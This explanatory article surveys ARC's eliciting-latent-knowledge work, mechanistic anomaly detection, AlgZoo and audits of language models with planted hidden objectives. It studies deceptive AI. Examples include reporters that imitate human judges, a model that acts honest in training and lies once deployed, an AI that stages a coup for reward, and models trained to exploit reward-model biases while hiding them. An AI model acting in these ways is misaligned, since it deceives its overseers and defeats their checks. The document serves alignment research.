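# Paul Christiano and ARC on eliciting what AI models know instead of reading their goals

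## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and why is it hard?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. It concerns facts that a model uses in its predictions but that people cannot check. For example, a model may correctly predict what a security camera will show after a burglar has tampered with it. The model's computation must then account for the tampering, but a person watching the footage cannot tell that it happened. Solving ELK would mean finding a way to train the model to report the tampering when asked.

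The researcher Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021, and its first technical report, published that December, was about this problem. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017 and had done foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. He returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026 and still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was also joining OpenAI's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he sits on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from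 all model evaluations.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. A search procedure tries many sequences on the predictor. People judge some of the forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the vault carries out the sequence whose footage that model rates highest.

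Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The owner can judge them only by the footage, and the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a convincing fake has replaced it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, gives the example of a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. A search for sequences that produce good-looking footage does not rule out those that fool the camera, and it will favour them where that is easier than stopping the thief.

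More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and his co-authors would install them but not rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and because the owner would end up in an arms race with their own vault. They also do not expect everyone to avoid systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. If that approach turns out to work very well, someone may build such a system despite the danger.

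Their alternative is to get the answer from the predictor itself. To correctly forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so it already contains the information that the owner lacks. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on that information, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the tampering worked.

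### Two reporters with the same training record

ARC adds a reporter, a second branch of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter also needs training. The standard procedure, gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to lower its loss, a score of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Here the desired outputs are people's answers, which are reliable only for situations people understand. One could, for example, let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in those cases will also do so in cases where people cannot tell what the correct answer is.

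To test that hope, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can compute probabilities for the others. The report also supposes that the people who label the training data reason with a Bayes net that has different nodes. Real networks are surely messier, but a training method that is supposed to work whatever the network learns has to work in this simple case too.

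Training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into human concepts. For example, if the predictor has a node for each point in space that records what is there, the direct translator finds the points that hold the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

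The table below is an invented illustration. In every row the question is whether the diamond is in the vault.

| Situation | Camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries the diamond out | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly, and takes the diamond | Photograph with tape at the edge | No | No | No |
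| After training: the vault's machinery removes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect image | Diamond | None (a person would say yes) | No | Yes |

Both reporters score three out of three in training, so they have the same loss and the data doesn't favour either. They give different answers only in the last row, where a person would be fooled, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the search can again pick plans that deceive the camera.

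Labelling errors make the problem worse. If the person who labelled the third row had overlooked the tape and written "yes", the human simulator would have copied the mistake and kept its perfect score, while the direct translator would have dropped to two out of three. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside because the problem arises even without them.

### Building and breaking

ARC tests ideas with a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If the argument holds,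 the breaker has to look for another counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. Training on easy questions fails this test because it could produce the human simulator instead of the good reporter.

A counterexample has to be blatant. The breaker must show that the model gives a wrong answer to a question it can interpret, about something as concrete as a missing diamond, while correctly predicting what follows from the diamond being gone. This standard lets the authors work without a definition of knowledge, which they admit they do not have. In their formal statement of the task, a solution takes a model M with loss L and supplies a modified model and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as M and do about as well on L. When asked a question Q, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows"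 to be worse than some other answer A′. The authors leave "knows" undefined and put it in quotation marks. The missing definition has mattered little so far, because the strategies they examine fail in cases where it is hard to dispute what the model knew.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects a strategy if it finds a single counterexample, however improbable the world it describes, so it uses "unsolved" in a very demanding sense. ARC is this strict because it fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. Considering the worst case is also faster, since researchers can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one on a real network. ARC acknowledges on its home page that this approach may miss strategies that exploit some structure real networks happen to have. Astral Codex Ten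 warned readers that many of the objections would seem speculative or bizarre. A counterexample of this kind shows that a method could fail on some conceivable network, but not whether anyone will ever train one like it.

### Better-informed labellers

If the footage can fool the people who label it, one remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the result. In an example from Christiano and his co-authors, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

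Training might then produce a more thorough imitator that checks for all hundred weaknesses before it answers. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every label, because a careful enough observer could recognise any tampering a human operator can devise. It fails when the tampering relies on something no human understands. ARC's example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through an effect in its transistors, under conditions that look innocent to everyone.

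The builder next proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding. The assistants could design experiments, propose hypotheses and explain what they find, and the better-educated operator could then stage subtler attacks and label them correctly. ARC grants, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and safe, though it is not at all sure that anyone can build them. It objects that the predictor and the humans learn in different ways. The predictor got its understanding from gradient descent, while humans and their assistants get theirs by "doing science", which here means improving their picture of the world in any way that they can follow as they do it. There is no reason why the two processes should need the same resources to learn the same things. For example, a system that can both predict how a protein folds and explain why it folds that way could easily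 take far more resources to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only makes the prediction.

ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computation than the unsafe system would. Within that budget, the best-informed humans may still know less than the predictor. A reporter that imitates them will agree with every label they produce, but it will miss any tampering that depends on things they didn't learn. ARC calls this plausible but offers no measurement, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely one thinks it is that gradient descent can learn more than AI-assisted science in at least one domain that matters.

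People might be able to adopt what gradient descent learns directly. A speculative technique called imitative generalization would search for the change to the human picture of the world that most improves human predictions. The difficulty is ontology mismatch, which means that the model may not represent the world in human concepts. The picture that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and a person who adopted it could forecast footage without being able to say whether the diamond was there. The standard example is a person who thinks in solid objects and a model that computes with atoms. ARC doubts that real mismatches will be so clean and worries more about messy ones, where the model's representations are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not resemble concepts at all.

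ARC thinks the task may still be possible. Someone given the complete source code of our universe, and able to watch it run, might find the people in it far sooner than science could have discovered the code. The right translation might be obvious once found, but ARC cannot yet describe a procedure by which people would recognise it.

### Penalties on the reporter

Better labels do not reliably separate the two reporters, so ARC turns to what goes on inside them. Training can minimise the loss on the questions plus a penalty on some property of the reporter. When both reporters have the same loss, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a property that always gives the direct translator the smaller penalty.

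Penalizing complexity could favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but only while the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator only has to specify which features of the predictor correspond to "diamond", "vault" and so on. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows. The translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, and it has no obvious bound. It may be small if the predictor represents solid bodies, but it grows with each further layer, such as molecules, atoms or fields. Once the translator is more complex than the simulator, the penalty selects the simulator. Limiting the reporter to a single kind of question makes the translator simpler but does not keep its complexity from growing. "Eliciting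 Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that the physics example is unrealistic and that the growth could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but argues that other mismatches could have the same effect.

A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. The human simulator has to run through human reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. With a big enough predictor, the lookup is slow too, because almost any question might involve consulting a great many of the nodes in a net of 10¹³. But here the simulator's computing time may also grow. Inference about the real world can be extremely hard, and a simulator that does it as well as possible will need more and more time, whereas the translator reuses work already done. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions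 never call for hard inference of a kind where the translator has the advantage. (An encrypted message does not help the builder, since neither reporter could decrypt it.) Christiano and his co-authors say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, and that a clever dataset might still give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

Another option is to penalise reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes the final footage. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, and who will steal only if nobody can find out. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe while the theft is still uncertain, so a reporter that stops at the first settled fact will answer that the diamond is safe.

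The other penalty applies to reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares it to catching a fake Chinese interpreter by playing a recording in Japanese or Klingon, which a fake would translate just as fluently. The human simulator works with many predictors because it needs only the footage. But training could instead produce a simulator that avoids the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if not. This check adds little complexity when the predictor has a short description, as simple physical laws do.

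### Why plain questions might be enough

ARC calls this problem narrow elicitation. The model has to answer correctly when the question already makes sense to the person asking and anyone who understood the situation would give the same answer. It does not have to teach people new concepts or decide borderline cases, such as whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry.

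The important questions are about why things look the way they do. If someone kidnaps a man and puts a double in his place, the camera shows the same face as yesterday. The model must not answer that it is the same man. An answer amounting to "something beyond your understanding" would be enough, even if it didn't describe what happened, because it would tell the person asking that the ordinary explanation is false.

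ARC thinks there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to learn, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. Whether people are alive and healthy has a clear answer as long as things go well, and it becomes ambiguous only after something has already gone wrong.

They also sketch a way to turn this into a goal for an AI system. A person today compares possible versions of himself tomorrow, with honest answers about what happened to each (one has missed a meal, another has eaten), and chooses which of them to trust with the next choice. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then does what it predicts the last person in the chain would approve. The scheme assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while an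 AI pursues complex plans, and that the AI can predict what these future people would say. Small errors at each step could add up. The authors reply that people already run this risk whenever they decide what sort of person to become. That is fair, though in ordinary life no powerful machine acts on a prediction of where those decisions will lead. They do not claim that the scheme is precise or even desirable as it stands. It also would not stop a model that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards, though they hoped the same techniques would help against that danger.

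### Forecasts, a contest and the years since

Christiano and his coauthors were optimistic in the report. They expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be a good deal closer to a solution or understand clearly what makes the problem difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of making enough progress within a year to change the whole picture at 25%. They were much less sure how much of the problem they had isolated, and wrote that matching one Bayes net to another might be half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth of it.

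Early in 2022 ARC invited outsiders to play the builder and propose ways to elicit latent knowledge. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could earn at least $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. ARC was surprised by how good the entries were and by how similar they were, with most exploring approaches it had already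 thought about.

ARC found counterexamples to the winning ideas too. Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example by helping it reconstruct the predictor's internal state, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. But a reporter can hide information for the second AI in the phrasing of its answers. Even if the rules prevent this, it can encode information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Another entrant proposed that small changes in the predictor's state should produce only small changes in the answers. That fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change that can greatly change the correct answers.

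A third idea was to enlarge the predictor in small steps and adapt an honest reporter at each one. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because this takes only small updates. The breaker replies that a growing predictor may start making predictions in an entirely new way, at first giving it little weight. An honest reporter would then need a complete second translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler.

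Since then ARC has announced no training strategy that withstands all its counterexamples. Its main successor idea is to find the normal reason why the diamond appears to stay in the vault and test whether that reason still applies on a new input. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this idea and calls it a "vague hope". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from 2026, an ARC researcher speaking for himself wrote that nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He added that some of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but that it is mostly on hold while they work on why models achieve a low loss.

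## Why does Christiano doubt that a model's goals can be read from its internals?

Since nobody knows how to train a reporter that is sure to be honest, researchers might skip the reporter and examine the network directly. Mechanistic interpretability does this, trying to understand in human terms how a network computes its outputs. Christiano and colleagues discuss it in an appendix to their 2021 report, beginning with a case where it works. Suppose a single neuron, one of the network's many small computing units, is active when the predictor takes the diamond to be in the vault. Researchers could find that neuron and check it without training the model to answer questions.

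Even then, researchers might pick the wrong neuron. A predictor may have one neuron for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person would think the diamond is there", and the two would agree in every case that people can check. The authors think researchers might tell them apart by how each relates to other neurons.

Interpretation is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps one more complicated than the predictor itself. An interpreter who can use functions that complicated can invent the structure they hoped to find. For example, a long enough formula could amount to a human simulator, and the interpreter would mistake its answers for the network's beliefs.

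Someone therefore has to decide which interpretation is right, and one test is consistency. Suppose two plans lead to nearly the same footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If an interpretation shows tampering only in the obvious case, it is probably tracking what people notice. But a bad interpretation could also look consistent. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that some way of cheating always exists, though they call their argument for this far from watertight. The interpreter would also have to judge which interpretation's concept is least likely to have been made up from scratch.

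If researchers could fully define such a test, they could use it to train a reporter, by penalising any reporter that fails, or to automate interpretability. Without it, they have only ad hoc methods and no assurance that these will work on more powerful models. The authors consider the two approaches "extremely closely related" because both need a way to tell a translation from an invention.

None of this shows that concepts in real networks are so tangled. In the language models of 2021, the authors saw some structures they could recognise and many they couldn't, and they thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people. They also named interpretability as one way the problem might turn out to be easy in practice. They thought their work differed from interpretability research mainly in method, since interpretability researchers mostly study existing networks, while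 ARC wanted something that would work no matter how the predictor reasoned.

### From beliefs to goals

The appendix is about beliefs, so applying its argument to goals is partly an inference. Christiano and his co-authors deliberately ask about objective facts rather than what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". In one of their examples, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people need to know whether it will make nanodrones that will try to kill everyone. If they get a true answer, they can stop the project without knowing why the AI systems wanted the factory.

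Facts also have the advantage that people can see, in easy cases, whether the diamond is there, which gives them reliable examples to train or test on. People may be unable to check a model's goals even in easy cases. In *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 post about rejoining the organisation, Christiano describes an AI that simply wants to be deployed as widely as possible, and so would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Such a model would be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training because this serves a different goal that it will pursue later.

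An interpreter looking for that goal would face a harder version of the diamond problem. "Goal" may be at least as complicated a function of the internals as "diamond", and the interpreter could not be sure of having even one example of a model with good goals for comparison. Christiano has not made this argument explicitly, but it follows from what he says about beliefs and about behaviour in evaluations.

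### Learning what the agent knows

Christiano took up the problem of latent knowledge after first worrying about goals, specifically that gradient descent might produce a competent agent that chooses its actions by their consequences. He hoped to "learn what the agent knows" without creating the agent.

The 2021 report illustrates this with Cakey, an AI rewarded for baking delicious cakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give every cake top marks. ARC would instead search for instructions that let people, with AI assistance, bake equally good cakes without training a system that cares only about cakes.

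Ontology mismatch is again the problem. The best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". An agent that cares only about what its sensors show can make good use of such a model, but people could not tell whether the actions it recommended were dangerous. Christiano and his co-authors thought translating the model into human concepts was much of the difficulty of the whole plan.

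Christiano and ARC were less sure what to do about learned optimisers, which are networks that search for plans or train further models as they run. Suppose a predictor meets an unfamiliar machine and quickly trains a small model of it. That inner model has latent knowledge too, and getting it out requires an inner reporter. The outer reporter may learn to produce an inner human simulator if training rewards it only for answers that people like.

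Christiano and his co-authors sketched three possible remedies. People could find out where the inner learning happens and apply their own method of training for honesty to it. They could require the model to supply evidence that each answer is good. A method that works on the outer model might also work unchanged on the inner one. Christiano and his co-authors put this work off until they had solved the simpler case, and admitted that most of the difficulty could lie in learned optimisation. They expected the practical measures they would then recommend to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models with learned optimisation. That is a serious limitation, since an AI that plans a takeover would presumably be an optimiser.

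### Predicting what a goal would change

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what a successful explanation of a chess network such as Leela Chess Zero would look like if no human could read it. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a description of a network's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's behaviour. Christiano answered that a good one would give the network's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games, though it would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

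The estimator would also never output that the network is not trying to win. But if the network did stop trying in some games, its estimated chance of winning those games would fall. Suppose the network normally beats an opponent 90% of the time but deliberately loses after one rare opening. An ordinary sample of games might never include that opening. If asked about it, the estimator should still give a low chance of winning, because a good explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to winning.

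Christiano treats takeover attempts the same way. The operator asks how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over. The operator doesn't have to know what the model wants, or whether "wanting" is a good description of what happens inside it.

He concedes that this fails if no investigation would reveal the takeover. One could ask about a tougher investigation, in which people shut down all the AI at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would give people most of what they need, but that the approach would still be "far from bulletproof". Eventually ARC would have to ask about the causes of what people observe as well as the observations themselves. He has some ideas for defining a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the footage,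 but says they are far from complete.

Another reader objected that a model's internals alone cannot show whether it serves human intent. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, one has to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how it affected other people, and whether changed circumstances justified departing from it. A complete account of the employee's brain would not answer these questions. Similarly, one can simplify a network's computation in endlessly many valid ways, and its weights do not determine which simplification matters to people.

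This is a good objection to the idea that explaining a model would by itself reveal whether it is aligned. It is weaker against the takeover example, where people set the standard by deciding what would look horribly wrong to them. The reader accepted that mechanistic explanations could help check narrower rules, such as whether a system had concealed information or taken an irreversible step without confirmation.

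### How small a network can anyone explain?

Christiano does not doubt all research on internals. In the same post he describes ambitious mechanistic interpretability as "quite similar to ARC's agenda", especially where researchers want results strong enough to train against. He thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed, though he admits he is biased, and he considers both approaches extremely hard.

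ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks published in January 2026, gives an idea of how hard it is to explain a network. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain one, researchers must estimate its accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC then compares the error of that estimate with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

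The simplest network in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC showed that its output consists of linear pieces, and that errors arise only where two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of roughly one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples.

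The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 neurons have a clear role. For example, one holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version, or use what it had learned to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. This is a small instance of the 2021 worry, because ARC had a sensible account of how a network could do the task but could not show that the trained network does it that way.

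Later in 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a "huge milestone" and that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". This sounds more pessimistic than the January account. He may have meant that ARC had no scalable method, since it had analysed the smallest networks largely by hand. One commenter replied with a tool that they said derives the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights and gets 95.3%, the same as sampling. The code was private, and the comment does not compare how much compute the two methods use, as ARC's challenge requires.

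### Searching for planted goals

The best evidence that people can find a model's goal comes from audits of models in which researchers planted one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing 52 made-up biases of reward models, the models that score outputs during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that later succeeded at the same challenge using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools.

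Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They left five biases out of the examples that taught the model to exploit biases, but it exploited those five too, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. After they trained it to conceal its objective, questioning almost never revealed that objective. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. One feature was active when the model quoted country populations, recommended films or added needless decimal places.

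This is close to the case of the single neuron. But the feature was also active on text about chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew what objective they had planted. They were not sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor uncover that objective.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to read a goal. In the earlier experiments, interpretability tools had helped auditors trace strange behaviour back to the training data, which in practice may be very rare or may not exist. Anthropic now trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description as closely as possible. Without access to the training data, an auditor using this method found the hidden motivation of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5 in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with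 less than 3% for auditors using other interpretability tools.

The reconstruction score is one possible way to choose between interpretations, but it is incomplete because a description can score well and still be wrong. Some descriptions mention details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to spot. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. It also calls the game a "toy model" of misalignment.

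It is also unclear whether auditors need to look inside a model at all. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. On the models easiest to audit, tools that used internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with those tools than with chat alone.

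In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone, but two tools that relied on prompting reached 15. In another, the tool found features about competitive programming, but the investigator still didn't guess that the model faked solutions by writing in the answers to the test cases. Even when a tool finds a relevant feature, someone has to work out what it means. *Pando* (2026) also found that when models truthfully explained their own behaviour, prompting did at least as well as every interpretability method. Results also depend on what the researchers planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three interpretability tools all helped find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

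Planted goals may also be unusually easy to read. The clearest example is in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), where some features directly named the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. But the researchers found these features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with others that did not, so they already knew where to look. *Diff Mining* (2026) relies on the differences that fine-tuning makes to a model's outputs to recover words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) from the kind of model used in the 2025 audit.

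AuditBench points out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and interpretable part of a network, and that a goal that emerged more diffusely could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to those that arise naturally. An audit for a natural goal would also be harder to score, since nobody would have a record of what the auditor was supposed to find.

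## Can unusual reasons be detected without understanding them?

Someone who doesn't know a model's goals may still be able to notice when it produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. The idea goes back to the 2021 report on latent knowledge, where Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was probably the approach they were most excited about, but also "unfortunately pretty vague".

They started from the fact that a reporter's answers have to be consistent with people's beliefs, such as the belief that a dropped object usually falls. The direct translator's answers are consistent because something inside the predictor makes dropped objects fall and the translator exposes it, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that makes sense of the footage. If researchers could trace why the answers are consistent, they might be able to tell the two reporters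 apart even when both give the same answer.

The authors used "reason" to mean, roughly, a way of verifying that a property holds. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will still be there after eleven. One can check that the predictor's outputs fit this expectation by running it on many inputs. But if one neuron represents the diamond being there after ten minutes and another represents it being there after eleven, one can verify the same thing much faster by finding a large weight between them. The authors considered training a reporter together with the reason for its consistency, and favouring reasons that were simple or that lay in the predictor rather than the reporter. They could not define either preference precisely.

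Within a year the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on this approach. In November 2022 it published Christiano's account of the approach, based on joint work with Mark Xu, under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. In the comments on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research, Christiano said they had first tried options that avoided philosophical problems, and had now "given up on the easy outs".

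### The normal reason for a diamond

The procedure begins with a set of cases in which the cameras show the diamond staying put and people are confident that it did. The predictor's success in forecasting this footage needs an explanation, because millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it from compatible angles, and it has to look the same from one moment to the next.

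An algorithm then searches for an explanation of why these weights produce that pattern on these inputs. The explanation has to cover how the weights work, so it isn't enough to say that people trained the predictor to match reality, which only explains where the weights came from. ARC has neither a full definition of such an explanation nor a general method for finding one, so everything that follows depends on getting both.

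When the predictor again forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, the algorithm tests whether the old explanation accounts for this forecast too. Suppose the old explanation amounts to light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the atoms change but the picture doesn't. The picture now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way, which the old explanation doesn't cover.

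Even an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond fails the test. A diamond's atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Here, someone engineered an enormous disturbance that left everything looking as before. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while leaving the normal reason intact. If someone did, he thinks one could plausibly define the act as not stealing the diamond.

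No human has to read the explanation. People choose the trusted cases and decide how to respond to an alarm, while a program computes how much of a forecast the explanation accounts for. It can do this whether or not parts of the explanation correspond to concepts like "diamond" or "photon". The explanation is like an unlabeled wiring diagram of everything that matters in the trusted cases. If a component outside the diagram determines the output in a new case, the program can detect this without knowing what the component does. Nobody has to work out what each neuron means, but the method depends heavily on the trusted cases.

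The method also differs from ordinary anomaly detection because it looks for unusual reasons behind an output rather than unusual inputs. A model may handle a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a new way. In ARC's notation, *f* is the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. ARC wants to know how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) on a new input *x*\* and the average of *f* on the trusted set comes from the reasons that explain the variation within the trusted set.

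### Leaving out the suspicious reasons

A real network will have many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and some may be bad. Even if nobody tampered in any trusted case, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability, and a complete explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering.

Christiano proposes assuming the worst about which reasons are bad. Suppose *N* separate reasons can make the diamond appear safe, and reason *k* does so with probability *p*ₖ. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people prepared the trusted cases carefully and believe that bad reasons make up at most a small share ε of the total. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total might then be the complete set of good ones. For each new case, the algorithm searches for a set of this kind that leaves the forecast unexplained, and raises an alarm if it finds one.

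Suppose 97% of the total comes from cases where nobody tries to steal the diamond, 2.9% from cases where a guard stops a thief, and 0.1% from cases where a thief fools the camera. With ε at 0.5%, a set can omit the fooled camera but neither of the other two reasons, so a forecast that depends on a fooled camera raises an alarm and one that depends on the guard doesn't. With ε at 3%, a set can also omit the guard, so a forecast that depends on the guard raises a false alarm. Christiano regards such false alarms as mild and manageable, since one can lower ε by preparing the trusted cases better.

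All this assumes that a program can tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. Christiano's test case comes from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n* for every *x*, which gives a quick test for primes. But rare composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass for every *x*. They pass by coincidence, not because they are nearly prime, and a small change to the test catches them. In every example Christiano knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient randomised method could separate them. He asked readers for counterexamples. He had no formal account of why this should always be possible, and ARC's post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is devoted to this question.

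### A deceptive model with one motive

Christiano hoped the same test would catch a deceptive model. His example is a network trained to predict videos that wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same knowledge of the world in both periods, but in training its decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary only with what it believes about the videos, while after deployment they vary with its strategy.

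If the detector picks up that difference, the operators can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano admits this may not be enough, because a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to work out the right answer even for a case they know is suspicious.

Vikrant Varma, a commenter, objected that deceptive reasoning also produces the model's good behaviour in training, so it will be part of the normal explanation. In reply, Christiano considered a model that decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against its operators, and in training always chooses the truth. An explanation that replaces this deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" accounts for the training behaviour equally well, but not for a later lie. The algorithm looks for an explanation that covers training but not the new case, so it would flag the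 lie.

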